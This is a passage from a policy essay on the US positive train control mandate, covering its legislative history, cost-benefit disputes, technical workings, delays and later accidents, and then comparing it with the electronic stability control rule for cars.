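On 24 September, 12 days after the crash, the House passed a merged bill, the *Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008*. It set a deadline of 31 December 2015 for installing positive train control, three years earlier than the Senate had wanted and a year later than the House had wanted. California's senators, Dianne Feinstein and Barbara Boxer, had introduced a separate bill after the crash to get the equipment installed sooner.

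The clearest change was in who had to comply. The final law applies to Class I railroads and to every operator of regular intercity or commuter passenger trains. Metrolink was a commuter operator, not a Class I railroad, so the two earlier bills might not have required it to equip its trains.

The crash may also have saved the bill. The FRA's safety programmes had lacked a current authorisation since 1998, and the House and Senate still had to reconcile their versions late in an election year. The Congressional Research Service concluded that Chatsworth "expedited" the legislation, and the timing alone does not support a much stronger claim. Some kind of train control law was already likely, though without the crash it might have come later and been narrower.

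The Senate approved the merged bill on 1 October by 74 votes to 24, on a day when it was also debating the bank rescue. Senators were voting on more than train control, because the House had added about $13 billion for Amtrak and other passenger rail. Tom Coburn, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, opposed the bill and objected to its Amtrak provisions, but said that it contained "a lot of great reforms", according to an article excerpted by Planetizen. Bush signed it on 16 October, although his administration had called a fixed deadline arbitrary and the technology unproven.

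The railroads never opposed positive train control outright, but their trade body, the Association of American Railroads, objected to a fixed deadline. It told Congress that the railroads were committed to installing the system where it made sense, mainly on busy main lines, and as funds allowed, and it was willing to submit plans within a year. A week before Bush signed the bill, two of the largest freight companies, Burlington Northern Santa Fe and Union Pacific, warned that the system was so complex that they might not finish installing it on time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Full coverage of September 2008 Metrolink crash and aftermath*.

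Unions representing signal workers and engineers also supported a requirement. But rail labour worried that companies would use the technology to cut train crews to one person.

### Which lines the law covers, and why toxic cargo counts

The law requires positive train control on lines with regular intercity or commuter passenger trains. It also covers Class I freight lines that carry both more than 5 million gross tons a year and any cargo that is poisonous to inhale, such as chlorine. The FRA can add other lines.

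Toxic cargo is among the criteria largely because of an accident at Graniteville, South Carolina, on 6 January 2005. Someone had left a hand-operated switch in the wrong position, so a freight train ran into a siding and hit a parked train. A tank car ruptured and released chlorine. The gas killed nine people and left 554 with trouble breathing, and about 5,400 people had to leave their homes. A similar release after a collision at Macdona, Texas, had killed three people in June 2004.

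A freight train usually carries only two or three people, so a collision between two freight trains normally puts few lives at risk. But if either train is carrying chlorine, the collision can kill people who live nearby. The tonnage threshold exempts the freight lines with the least traffic.

The rule also gave railroads a reason to move toxic cargo off some lines. The FRA at first used 2008 traffic to decide which lines needed positive train control, and made railroads pass two safety tests before they could exclude one. The Association of American Railroads sued, and under a settlement the FRA abandoned the tests in 2012. A railroad could now exclude a line if it would carry no passengers or toxic cargo by the end of 2015. The change affected about 10,000 miles, and the FRA estimated that it would save $620 million over 20 years, while the extra accidents would cost $18.7 million to $26.7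 million, both at a 7% discount rate.

### The estimates of cost and benefit

The FRA's 2004 study compared a simpler system, which would add a layer of protection to existing signalling and prevent 85% of the relevant accidents, with a more ambitious one that would control train movements itself and prevent 98%. The FRA had set these percentages as design targets, since no large system existed to measure. Even for the simpler system, the lowest estimate of yearly maintenance costs was more than twice the highest estimate of yearly savings from preventing train accidents.

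The study was much more favourable once it included business benefits. Zeta-Tech, a consultancy the FRA had hired, argued that the same equipment would help dispatchers manage traffic. Randolph Resor, Michael Smith and Pradeep Patel had calculated in 1997 that learning each train's position every 3.5 minutes instead of every 17 would cut travel times by 2.3%. In 2005 they made a wider case for large business benefits. With faster, more reliable trains, railways would need fewer locomotives and wagons, and customers could hold less stock. Some freight would also move from trucks to trains. The FRA estimated that by 2010 this shift would save $266 million to $511 million a year by reducing road accidents, far more than the equipment would save by preventing train accidents.

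The railroads disputed nearly all of this. They said that many delays happened in yards, that cautious automatic braking could slow traffic, and that other technology already provided some of the benefits. They added that they would have bought the system already if the savings were that large. The FRA accepted some of the criticism and cut Zeta-Tech's estimates by 75% for better dispatching and 60% for extra track capacity.

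The FRA had a good answer to the last objection. It estimated that competition forced railroads to pass on about 80% of any productivity gain to their customers, so they would pay the full cost of the system and keep about a fifth of the savings. Railroads also wanted a return of around 20% a year on new investments. A railroad could therefore sensibly refuse a system that benefited the country as a whole. This is a better argument for a mandate than the accident figures, but it depends on the business benefits being real.

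Roskind's 2009 analysis covered the system the law required. He left business benefits out of the main estimate and tested them separately. The table gives both sets of figures. Discounting gives future costs and benefits less weight, so the totals are smaller at 7% than at 3%.

| Estimate | Costs | Benefits from fewer train accidents | Possible further benefits | Period and discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
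| Federal Railroad Administration, 2004, simpler system | $1.2–2.2 billion to install, then $182–335 million a year | $35–83 million a year | $371 million–1.22 billion a year to shippers | Yearly figures, not discounted |
| Federal Railroad Administration, 2004, more ambitious system | $2.0–3.7 billion to install, then $307–551 million a year | $40–96 million a year | $1.55–2.52 billion a year to shippers | Yearly figures, not discounted |
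| Roskind, 2009 | $9.55 billion | $440 million | $6.3 billion, business and social | 20 years, 7% |
| Roskind, 2009 | $13.2 billion | $674 million | $14.1 billion, business and social | 20 years, 3% |

At a 7% discount rate, the costs of $9.55 billion are almost 22 times the benefits of $440 million. At 3%, they are just under 20 times the benefits. If all the possible further business benefits arrived, total benefits at 7% would be $6.74 billion, and costs would be about 1.4 times benefits. At 3%, benefits would slightly exceed costs. The choice of discount rate therefore matters much less than whether the business benefits are real.

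Maintenance makes up 57% of the cost at the 7% rate. The FRA assumed that annual maintenance would cost 15% of the purchase price, while its advisory committee had used 10% in 1999. In 2004 the FRA saw little basis for preferring either number. Using 10% would lower the total cost to about $7.7 billion, still about 18 times the safety benefits.

The FRA's installation estimate, however, was too low. In 2009 the agency estimated that buying and installing the equipment would most likely cost $5.5 billion, and at most $9.4 billion. By 2018 it expected full implementation to cost about $14 billion, even though the requirement by then covered roughly 60,000 miles instead of 70,000.

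In April 2010 the Association of American Railroads filed a study in which the consultancy Oliver Wyman rejected the idea of substantial business benefits. Progressive Railroading (2010) reported that the consultancy also warned that the expense could leave railroads less money for other safety technology. The Chlorine Institute, which represents companies that make and ship chlorine, replied that the benefits had been understated. Both sides had an interest in the argument, since the railroads wanted relief from the rule and chlorine shippers had reason to fear that railroads would blame them for its cost and raise their rates.

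The railroads' behaviour was not entirely consistent with their testimony. Roskind pointed out that several were already developing positive train control and would very likely have continued without a law. Legal Planet's *The Curious Case of Positive Train Control* (2013) called the safety case "really terrible", but noted that the railroads had not really opposed the law and were still asking only for exemptions, flexibility and more time. It suggested that they might see the system as a first step towards a more computerised railway. But some companies' willingness to invest on routes they chose does not show that it was worth equipping every route the law covered.

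Roskind wrote that the costs would far exceed the benefits but that the law required the FRA to issue the rule anyway. The Government Accountability Office, which reviews major rules for Congress, listed the same totals in *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010) and found that the FRA had followed the required procedures.

### What Congress did not analyse

Jerry Ellig and Michael Horney read six congressional hearings held between 2005 and 2007 and the main committee reports on the bills, looking for the analysis that an agency would have had to produce. Witnesses agreed that positive train control would prevent accidents caused by human error, but none estimated how many. The only cost estimate in the hearings, $5 billion to $8 billion, came from the head of Burlington Northern Santa Fe. Only one witness, from the FRA, mentioned the agency's 2004 study, and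 the committee reports did not mention its conclusions.

Ellig and Horney found no discussion of other ways to reduce human error, or of what would happen if the law covered more or fewer routes. They also noticed a statistic that may have misled members of Congress, much as the 94% figure has misled people about car crashes. An NTSB official testified that human factors caused 91% of head-on, rear-end and side collisions, but the FRA's figure for all train accidents was 38%.

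Ellig and Horney published their paper at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that is generally sceptical of regulation, and they scored Congress against a test designed for agencies. Their search also could not cover private discussions among members and their staff, including those during the September negotiations. Still, the committees could have discussed a study that Congress had ordered, and nothing in the published record suggests that they did.

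Congress could instead have started with lines that carried both passengers and freight, and decided about the rest once some railroads had working systems. In 2001 the NTSB had recommended giving priority to high-risk corridors used by commuter and intercity trains. Congress could also have spent more on preventing deaths where most of them occur. The Congressional Research Service counted 7,695 rail-related deaths in the ten years to February 2016, of which 95% were trespassers or people killed at road crossings. Seventy-five were passengers, and not all of those died in collisions or derailments. The railroads had made much the same point about crossings in 1928.

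### Whether Congress was right to act anyway

One defence of the law is that averages understate rare disasters, because twenty years of accidents might not include one like a large chlorine release in a city. The FRA's estimate made some allowance for this, since high-profile accidents like Graniteville and Chatsworth accounted for 41% of the benefits. Costs still exceeded benefits by about $860 million a year at the 7% rate. To make up that shortfall at the Department of Transportation's 2012 value of $9.1 million per life, the system would have to prevent about 94 more deaths a year, or one accident killing more than 900 people every decade. Such an accident is possible, but the collisions the NTSB used in its campaign killed a few dozen people at most.

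People may also reasonably give extra weight to the deaths of train passengers, who cannot see the signal or reach the brake, and of people who live beside a freight line, who have not even chosen to travel. But deaths and injuries made up about $309 million of the $440 million in safety benefits. For safety alone to justify the cost, Congress would have had to value them roughly 30 times as highly as the FRA did.

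The long delay is a better argument for the law. The FRA would never have ordered positive train control under its usual test, and no single company could get the full benefit alone. A commuter railroad would gain little protection if the freight trains on its track lacked the equipment, and freight companies had little reason to pay for a commuter railroad's safety. A law can solve this problem by making everyone install compatible systems at about the same time. Ellig and Horney complained that nobody had explained why railroads would not fix the problem themselves, but the FRA had given much of the explanation in its 1998 letter.

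This argument is strongest where passenger and freight trains share busy track, as they did at Chatsworth. In 2004 the FRA accepted that some advanced systems on busy or fast passenger lines were justified on safety grounds alone. Congress therefore had a reasonable case for overruling the regulator on such lines, but a much weaker case for including tens of thousands of miles of freight line under the same deadline without first asking what a smaller programme would cost.

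The law's deadlines may also have reduced the benefits. The expected gains in capacity and fuel use depended on a more advanced form of train control than the law required. In 2018 the Congressional Research Service reported that no American railroad was installing it, because of the extra cost and the difficulty of meeting the deadlines.

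## How positive train control works and what it has done

Positive train control continuously predicts where a train would stop if its brakes came on now, and applies them if the train is about to run out of room to stop. Most older train-stop systems check a train only at fixed points on the track. Congress specified which accidents positive train control had to prevent but let the railroads choose the technology. Five certified designs are in use. The most common is the Interoperable Electronic Train Management System (I-ETMS), which all the largest freight railroads and most commuter railroads outside the Northeast use.

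### From the dispatcher to the brakes

Before a train leaves, the I-ETMS computer on the locomotive receives details of the locomotives and cars from the railroad's office. It also receives any temporary speed limits and the train's movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a certain point. According to the manufacturer's description, Wabtec's *Interoperable Electronic Train Management System (I-ETMS)*, the computer finds the train's position by satellite and looks it up in an onboard track database. Trackside radio units transmit the state of signals and switches as the train approaches them.

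The database covers more than 200 characteristics of the track and trackside equipment, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Positive Train Control* (2015). Errors in this data can make the system fail. According to the Congressional Research Service, an audit of Japan's automatic train control after a deadly derailment there in 2005 found that the system's trigger speeds on many curves were too high to prevent a derailment.

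The computer uses all this to calculate a braking curve, which gives the highest speed at each point that would still let the train stop in time. A second, slightly more cautious curve triggers a warning on the engineer's display. If the engineer does not then slow down enough, the computer applies a penalty brake and stops the train. The engineer cannot hold off the brakes by pressing a button to acknowledge the warning, as was possible with the acknowledging lever of 1924.

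A passenger train travelling at 79 mph (35.3 metres per second) that can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared needs about 1,250 metres to stop, which is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration. Each second of warning adds 35 metres, so to give the engineer 20 seconds, the computer must sound the alarm about 1,950 metres before the stopping point. If the train brakes at only 0.4 metres per second squared, it needs about 1,560 metres to stop and will overrun the stopping point by about 310 metres.

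The computer cannot measure the deceleration in advance, and for a long freight train it has to estimate braking force from limited information, so designers add a safety margin. In *Freight Train Positive Train Control Braking Enforcement Algorithm Research and Testing*, Pate, Anaya and Brosseau (2019) simulated stops repeatedly under varying conditions and found that I-ETMS met its target of stopping the train short of the limit 99.5% of the time. But the margin can make the system warn and brake considerably earlier than a competent crew would. Railroads told the researchers about unwanted braking on steep grades and during slow approaches to a stopping point, while crews were handling their trains normally.

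Pate and colleagues compared four ways of estimating a train's braking force. In the most effective one, the crew briefly applied the brakes while the train was moving so that the computer could measure the result and adapt to that train on that day. The other three used estimates from the office, which were less accurate but probably easier to implement.

### Which accidents it can prevent

The law targets four kinds of accident: collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, trains entering a work zone without permission, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2018 that positive train control should prevent less than 2% of the roughly 2,000 train collisions and derailments in the United States each year. Most of the rest happen in rail yards and are usually less severe.

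Positive train control does not stop a train for a car on a level crossing or a person on the track, and those accidents account for nearly all rail deaths. It also does not prevent mechanical failures on the train or most track defects, although it can respond to a broken rail if trackside equipment detects one. Engineers could add sensors that brake a train when a vehicle is blocking a crossing. The law does not require them, though they might save more lives than preventing train collisions does.

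The Federal Railroad Administration's *Information Guide on Positive Train Control* (2022) describes gaps in protection even within the four categories. Most versions rely on the existing signalling to detect other trains. If the signalling fails to detect a train, the signal behind that train may show a clear line, and positive train control may then let another train hit it. Positive train control also protects a work zone only if the dispatcher has entered it into the system. In one case, a worker requested protection for the wrong track.

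The largest gap in positive train control is at restricted speed, which trains use when the line ahead may not be clear. The engineer must go slowly enough to stop within half the distance they can see, and never faster than 20 mph. The system can enforce the 20 mph limit, or 15 mph on some railroads, but it cannot measure how far the engineer can see. On lines with signals, it may also let a train approach a wrongly set switch at restricted speed instead of stopping the train.

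### Running without the system

An engineer can disconnect the system, or "cut it out", but doing so without permission can lead to a fine or disqualification from the job. If the equipment fails or someone cuts it out during a journey, the train may continue at reduced speed. The limits below come from the federal rule *PTC system use and failures*, as it stood in the eCFR in July 2026.

| Other protection on the line | Passenger train | Freight train with toxic cargo | Other freight train |
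|---|---|---|---|
| No block signals | 40 mph | 30 mph | 40 mph |
| Block signals | 59 mph | 40 mph | 49 mph |
| Cab signals with automatic train control | 79 mph | 79 mph | 79 mph |

The limits of 49, 59 and 79 mph are each 1 mph below a threshold in the 1947 order. The crew must report the failure as soon as it is safe and practicable. If the fault is on the locomotive, the train may go only as far as the next repair point ahead designated by the railroad. Under a rule that took full effect in 2023, a train generally may not leave if its system fails to start before departure.

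Crews can also weaken the protection within the rules by putting the system into a switching mode to shunt cars, and they have to restore full protection afterwards. Carrier Management (2023) reported that the system reminds an engineer who forgets, but only after the train has gone several miles, and the NTSB noted that the train could derail before then. The board thought railroads relied too much on written rules to keep crews from misusing this mode on main lines.

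### Why the deadline moved from 2015 to 2020

In February 2013, an FRA official could name only four railroads that might meet the deadline of 31 December 2015. The railroads had to combine more than 20 major components, many of them new and none designed to work with so many others. One important part of I-ETMS kept falling behind schedule, and smaller railroads had trouble getting equipment and support from the few suppliers.

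Radio also caused delays. Railroads had expected the Federal Communications Commission to set aside enough spectrum for them, but they had to buy it themselves, according to WFAE (2016). They also had to wait for approval of thousands of trackside antennas.

The law required the different systems to be interoperable, so that one railroad's locomotive would be protected on another's track. This mattered because American railroads often run trains on each other's lines. One large freight company told the Government Accountability Office that it had 260 tenant railroads and had to work out which of them needed the equipment. Equipping a locomotive cost about $55,000, a serious problem for small companies, some of which ran used locomotives worth $75,000. CSX, a large freight railroad, put its total cost at $2.4 billion. Commuter railroads depended mostly on state and local money, along with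 about $2 billion in federal loans and grants by 2018.

By September 2015, 20 of the 29 railroads that the Government Accountability Office interviewed expected to finish between one and five years late, and three more could not give a date. The FRA had threatened fines of up to $25,000 for wilfully failing to finish a section of track. METRO Magazine's *GAO* (2015) reported that railroads had warned Congress they would probably have to stop traffic on major routes without an extension. The Senate Commerce Committee said the accountability office's findings showed that an extension was necessary.

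The railroads' threat to shut down worked because Congress had little leverage over them. Fining them would not have supplied the missing software, and a shutdown would have hurt commuters and shippers more than it hurt the officials who had set the deadline. On 29 October 2015, two months before the deadline, Congress postponed it to the end of 2018. A railroad could get up to two more years if it had installed all its hardware and acquired its spectrum by then and the FRA approved its schedule.

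These conditions were probably more useful than the original deadline, because regulators could check them before the system was finished. The Government Accountability Office had criticised the FRA for not collecting enough information to monitor each railroad's progress. A 2016 FRA report that PBS covered found that some railroads had not yet equipped any locomotives or built any radio towers. Progressive Railroading (2018) reported that at the end of 2017 the system was running on 56% of the required freight mileage but only 24% of the passenger mileage.

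On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the FRA announced that positive train control was operating on all 57,536 required route miles, about 41% of the American rail network.

### Philadelphia, DuPont and Cayce

Trains kept crashing in ways that positive train control could have prevented. On 1 December 2013, a Metro-North commuter train entered a 30 mph curve in the Bronx at 82 mph, killing four people. The line already had automatic train control, but Metro-North's version kept trains a safe distance apart without enforcing the curve's speed limit. After the crash, the FRA ordered the railroad to add speed control.

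On 12 May 2015 an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia at 106 mph on a curve with a 50 mph limit, killing eight passengers. The sideways force on the train was more than four times what it would have been at the limit. The NTSB found that radio calls about a nearby train, which someone had hit with projectiles, had distracted the engineer. He probably thought he had already passed the curve and reached the track beyond it, where the limit was 110 mph. Amtrak had decided, based on a risk analysis, not to fit automatic train control to that stretch of track. Positive train control would have prevented the accident, and Amtrak has since installed it there.

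The Philadelphia crash was a strong argument for positive train control and briefly stalled the effort in Congress to extend the 2015 deadline, but it did nothing to make that deadline achievable.

Two more accidents happened between the original deadline and the extended one. On 18 December 2017 an Amtrak train derailed near DuPont, Washington, after entering a 30 mph curve at almost 80 mph, killing three people. On 4 February 2018 another Amtrak train ran through a wrongly set switch at Cayce, South Carolina, and hit a parked freight train, killing the Amtrak engineer and conductor. Railroad workers had suspended the signals on that stretch while they installed positive train control equipment. The system was not yet in use on either line.

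The extension is hard to blame for these five deaths, because most railroads could not have finished by 2015 under any deadline. Without it, they would have had to stop their trains, slow them down or run them illegally. A better criticism is that railroads and regulators could have done more to protect lines that were waiting for the new system. Railroads could have used a temporary second crew member at sharp curves years before DuPont, as the FRA required Metro-North to do after the Bronx derailment. At Cayce, the installation work itself removed a layer of protection, and a low speed limit while the signals were suspended would have made a collision much less dangerous.

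### Failures and outages since 2020

According to the FRA's October 2024 proposal to change its rules, the system failed to start on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains in 2023, or roughly three trains a day across the country. The proposal also reports eight known outages that year that each affected several trains, but there may have been others because railroads report them voluntarily. Estimating the failure rate would also require the number of trains on which the system started successfully.

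A wider outage can strand passengers and hold up freight, because a train without a working system may not depart. The FRA proposed letting railroads keep running trains for 24 hours after such an outage, under the same speed limits that apply when the system fails during a trip. After that, trains would have to run at restricted speed. The agency intended this two-stage limit to keep traffic moving while giving railroads a strong reason to make repairs quickly. It estimated that this change and two smaller ones would produce net benefits of $81.8 million over ten years, at a 2% discount rate.

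Railroads strongly supported the idea. Unions accepted the aim but worried that companies would use the new flexibility to put off repairs. By July 2026 the FRA had not added the two-stage rule to the regulation, which still contained the expired exceptions.

Railroads can still ask for permission case by case. On 5 December 2025, Brightline and the Florida East Coast Railway asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to let them operate during a temporary outage of their systems. In February 2026, Chicago's commuter railroad requested two planned outages for network maintenance and new firewall hardware. The one clear rule change in 2025 was minor. The FRA's *Repealing a Redundant Reporting Requirement* (2025) removed a twice-yearly performance report that duplicated a quarterly one, and kept the quarterly report.

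Positive train control can also stop or slow trains unnecessarily. According to an FRA research project on reliability, these false activations can seriously disrupt traffic. A needless stop is usually less dangerous for a train than for a car on a motorway, since the signals should keep the next train well back. But delays cost money and may make crews and managers keener to run without the system.

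### Collisions at restricted speed

On 2 March 2024 a Norfolk Southern freight train near Easton, Pennsylvania, passed a signal that allowed it to enter an occupied block at restricted speed. According to *NTSB report on NS rear-end collision urges FRA to finish research* (Stephens, 2025), the engineer knew that another train was in the block but assumed it was still moving. A curve, high ground and vegetation hid the other train until it was about eight car lengths away. The restricted-speed rule required the engineer to be going slowly enough to stop within about four car lengths.

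The moving train hit the stationary one at 13 mph, well below the limit that positive train control could enforce. Three cars derailed onto the next track, where a third train struck them just over a minute later. Four crew members had minor injuries, and two locomotives ended up partly in the Lehigh River.

The NTSB blamed the engineer's failure to follow the restricted speed rule, and named the lack of protection from positive train control as a contributing factor. In a 2023 report, it had asked the FRA to develop ways of closing this gap. This is difficult because the system does not know precisely enough where the train ahead is. The report also criticised the exemptions for passenger terminals, which the board considered obsolete, according to Trains. In 2016, a train had run past the end of the track at Hoboken, New Jersey, killing one person. In 2018, however, the board had noted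 that positive train control was poorly suited to terminals, because stopping distances there are very short and trains in tunnels cannot receive satellite signals.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed*, published in September 2026, warns about seven collisions between February 2024 and May 2026, including the one at Easton. The train was travelling at 20 mph or less in five of them, and at 27 and 30 mph in the other two. The FRA did not explain how those two trains exceeded the restricted-speed limit.

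The FRA's main concern was that some crews had begun to treat the enforced speed limit as the safe speed. The system's Restricted Mode typically enforces only that limit and does not detect standing equipment or wrongly set switches. The agency also found that railroads were not testing crews enough on stopping within the distance the rule requires. It recommended more training and more realistic tests, but the advisory created no new legal duties.

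This is plausible evidence of over-reliance, but not proof that positive train control has made restricted speed more dangerous. The findings are preliminary, and the FRA also listed distraction and poor train handling among the causes. Trains collided at restricted speed before the system was complete, including two at Kingman, Arizona, in 2018. To show that crews had become less careful, one would need to compare the number of such collisions per mile run at restricted speed before and after the system arrived.

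When the FRA announced full coverage in 2020, its administrator, Ronald Batory, said the system did not replace the people who operate and maintain trains (Progressive Railroading, 2020). By design, this is literally true at restricted speed.

### Whether the railways are safer

The FRA once estimated that positive train control could have prevented an average of seven deaths and 22 injuries a year between 1987 and 1997. Deaths on that scale are too few, and too concentrated in occasional disasters, for a few quiet years to prove much. Chatsworth, the Bronx, Philadelphia, DuPont and Cayce were five fatal passenger train accidents of the relevant kinds in the 13 years from 2008 to 2020. If they had continued at the same rate, one would expect about 2.3 in the next six years, and there would be about a 10% chance of having none, even if the system did nothing. (Starting the count in the year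 of Chatsworth probably makes the old rate look a little too high, so the true chance would be somewhat larger.)

Other things changed while railroads were installing positive train control. The FRA restricted phone use after the Chatsworth collision, Metro-North added speed control after the Bronx derailment, and commuter railroads cut service during the pandemic, just as the system was coming into use on the last lines. The FRA says that overall railway safety has improved in recent years, but the overall record includes many accidents that positive train control was never meant to prevent.

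The gradual installation allows a better comparison because equipped and unequipped lines were operating at the same time. The share of required freight mileage with a working system rose from 16% at the end of 2016 to 56% a year later. For each line, researchers could compare the rate of the four relevant kinds of accident per mile run before and after it received the system. They would have to account for railroads largely choosing the order in which they equipped their lines, and they would have few serious accidents to study.

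Railroads also report to the FRA each quarter how many accidents the system has prevented. The computer often brakes earlier than a careful crew would, so some trains that it stops would have stopped anyway. A useful count would separate these cases from those in which the engineer had not begun to brake, and the locomotive's recorder should usually show the difference.

At Philadelphia the train was travelling at more than twice the limit on a curve whose position and speed limit were both known. A working system would have slowed it without having to identify an obstacle or guess what the engineer intended. The engineering therefore gives good reason to expect positive train control to prevent most accidents like that one, but the accident statistics are much weaker evidence of how many it has prevented so far.

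Canada's Transportation Safety Board was still pressing for positive train control in 2026, after a near-collision, according to Progressive Railroading's *Canada board continues push for PTC following near-collision*. Near-collisions are more common than collisions, so comparing consistent records of them on lines with and without the system could show its effect sooner than comparing deaths.

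## Electronic stability control, required in every new American car

Electronic stability control (ESC), like positive train control, brakes a vehicle without waiting for the operator. It became compulsory in new American cars less than four and a half years after NHTSA published its rule, while positive train control took twelve years to reach the lines Congress had chosen for it. Hardly anyone opposed the ESC rule. Carmakers had already sold millions of vehicles with the system, so researchers could measure its effect on crashes before the government required it.

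### How the system corrects a skid

In ordinary driving, a car turns in proportion to how far the driver turns the steering wheel. Above about half a g of sideways acceleration on a dry road, the car may turn much more or much less than the driver expects, and it may respond late. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), which made the system compulsory, points out that average drivers have no experience of this range. A skilled driver can sometimes stop a spin by briefly steering the other way, but most people in a panic will not do this.

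An ESC computer uses the steering angle and the car's speed to work out the path the driver wants. Other sensors measure the car's sideways acceleration and its yaw rate, or how fast its heading is changing. A car that drives halfway around a circle in ten seconds turns through 180 degrees, so its yaw rate is 18 degrees per second.

Suppose a driver enters a left-hand bend with a radius of 80 metres at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph). To follow the bend, the car needs a yaw rate equal to its speed divided by the radius, which is 0.25 radians per second, or about 14 degrees per second. Its sideways acceleration is 5 metres per second squared, roughly half a g. Then the rear tyres begin to slide outwards, and the yaw sensor reads 20 degrees per second. The car is rotating to the left faster than the bend requires, and it will end up sideways if nothing changes.

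The computer responds by braking the right front wheel. The backward force on that side twists the car to the right, which slows its rotation. The computer also cuts engine power and can brake other wheels if the car needs to slow down more. If the front tyres had slid instead, the car would have turned too little, with a yaw rate of perhaps 9 degrees per second, and the computer would have braked the left rear wheel to pull the nose into the bend.

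No driver, however skilled, could brake individual wheels with one pedal. Braking them individually also keeps working near the limit of the tyres' grip, where turning the steering wheel further has little effect. But it cannot create grip, so a car that enters a bend much too fast will still leave the road, though it probably won't be spinning when it does. Stability control also cannot help a driver who has fallen asleep, because it corrects the car towards wherever the driver is steering.

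### Rollovers and the 2005 transport act

The law behind the mandate addressed vehicle rollovers and did not mention driver error. Rollovers killed 10,836 people in cars and light trucks in 2005, about a third of the occupants who died in crashes that year. Sport utility vehicles (SUVs) were especially prone to rolling over because of their height.

NHTSA first tried to reduce rollovers by publishing ratings of new vehicles' rollover resistance, starting in 2001. Manufacturers responded by making many SUVs wider, which helped, but buyers still wanted tall vehicles with plenty of ground clearance. Vehicle shape was also only part of the problem. In about 95% of single-vehicle rollovers, something such as a kerb, a ditch or soft soil trips the vehicle, usually after it has left the road. A system that keeps vehicles on the road could therefore prevent many rollovers without making the vehicles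 harder to tip.

A section of a large transport act passed by Congress in 2005 ordered NHTSA to set performance criteria that would reduce rollovers, "consistent with stability enhancing technologies". The section left the choice of technology to NHTSA and did not name ESC. It required a proposal by 1 October 2006 and a final rule by 1 April 2009. Unlike the positive train control law, it set no date for installing the equipment, so NHTSA chose one after looking at six manufacturers' confidential production plans. The agency was already studying the technology when the act passed, and published its final rule on 6 April 2007, almost two years before the deadline.

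### The evidence from cars already sold

Researchers at the University of Iowa put 120 ordinary drivers in a simulator and gave them three emergencies: a vehicle backing into their lane, a bend that tightened unexpectedly, and a sudden gust of wind. Half drove with ESC and half without. Drivers lost control in 50 of 179 runs without the system and in 6 of 179 runs with it, a reduction of 88%. This is good evidence that the system works when a driver is trying to keep control, but the researchers chose emergencies that suited it, and many drivers on real roads crash for other reasons.

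Most of the crash studies used the same design. Researchers picked models that went from no ESC to standard ESC, then compared crashes of the last cars built without it and the first built with it. To account for differences in how many of these cars were on the road and how far people drove them, they compared the number of crashes that ESC might prevent with the number in a control group that it almost certainly would not prevent, such as those in which another vehicle hit a stationary car.

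In 2004 NHTSA estimated that ESC cut fatal single-vehicle crashes by 30% for cars and 63% for SUVs. The sample was small, with only 25 such crashes involving SUVs with ESC, and most of the cars were Mercedes-Benzes and BMWs. A study by Farmer for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, published the same year, found a 56% reduction for cars and SUVs together. *Effect of ESC (electronic stability control) on tree and pole impacts* reports that within a month, American carmakers announced they would phase in ESC as standard on SUVs. With more data, NHTSA raised its estimates to 35% for cars and 67% for SUVs before issuing the rule.

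Owners of luxury cars might drive differently from other people, so the result might not have held for cheaper models. Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, examined fatal crashes from 1994 to 2011 involving 59 models of car and 54 of light truck, a category that includes SUVs, pickups and vans. He used at most three model years on either side of the switch to ESC. For cars, control crashes fell from 1,437 without ESC to 986 with it, while crashes that began with a rollover fell from 353 to 98. These rollovers therefore fell from about 25 per 100 control crashes to about 10, or by 60%.

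Kahane estimated that stability control reduced all fatal single-vehicle crashes, except those with pedestrians, cyclists or animals, by 37.8% for cars (95% confidence interval 29.8% to 44.8%) and 55.9% for light trucks (49.6% to 61.4%). He left out models that gained rollover curtains, a type of airbag, at the same time as stability control, because the curtains could have saved some of the same people.

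These studies were not randomised. At any given date, cars with ESC are slightly newer, and their owners may be more careful. However, ESC had no significant effect on fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, which usually happen without the driver losing control. If careful owners explained most of the result, those collisions should have fallen too.

The newest evaluation includes crashes that killed nobody. Webb (2025), in *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, used a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015 and found that ESC reduced the risk of a single-vehicle crash that began with a rollover by 47.7%, after adjusting for speed and type of vehicle. (The report also says that the odds fell by 51.6%, but this looks like a slip. Its model implies that the odds fell *to* about 51.6% of their previous level, a drop of about 48%.)

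### What the 2007 rule requires

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 126 covers cars, light trucks and buses weighing up to 10,000 pounds when fully loaded. Electronic stability control must be able to brake each of the four wheels separately and reduce engine power. It must work at any forward speed above 15 km/h (9.3 mph), even while the driver is braking.

Each model must also pass a test in which a machine swerves the steering wheel one way and then the other before returning it to straight ahead, while the vehicle coasts at 50 mph. One second after the wheel is straight again, the vehicle's yaw rate must have dropped to at most 35% of its peak, and after 1.75 seconds to at most 20%. Most vehicles without ESC spin out. A manufacturer could pass the test by building a vehicle that barely responds to steering, so the rule also requires most vehicles to move at least six feet sideways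 within 1.07 seconds of the start of the manoeuvre.

NHTSA could not devise a reliable test for the opposite problem, in which the front tyres slide and the car turns too little. It thought developing one would take several more years, so it specified the equipment instead and said it could ask manufacturers for documents showing how their systems handled such skids.

The agency expected ESC to add $111 to the cost of a vehicle that already had anti-lock brakes, and $479 to one that did not. But manufacturers already planned to put it in 71% of new light vehicles by model year 2011, up from 29% in 2006. The rule therefore added an average of only $58 per new vehicle, or $985 million a year in total.

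NHTSA predicted that ESC would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle on the road had it. The agency credited the rule with only 1,547 to 2,534 of those lives, because manufacturers would have installed most of the systems anyway. The rule would cost at most $450,000 for each life saved or equivalent number of injuries prevented, about a twentieth of the $9.1 million at which the Department of Transportation valued a life in 2012. By contrast, the costs of positive train control were about 20 times its safety benefits.

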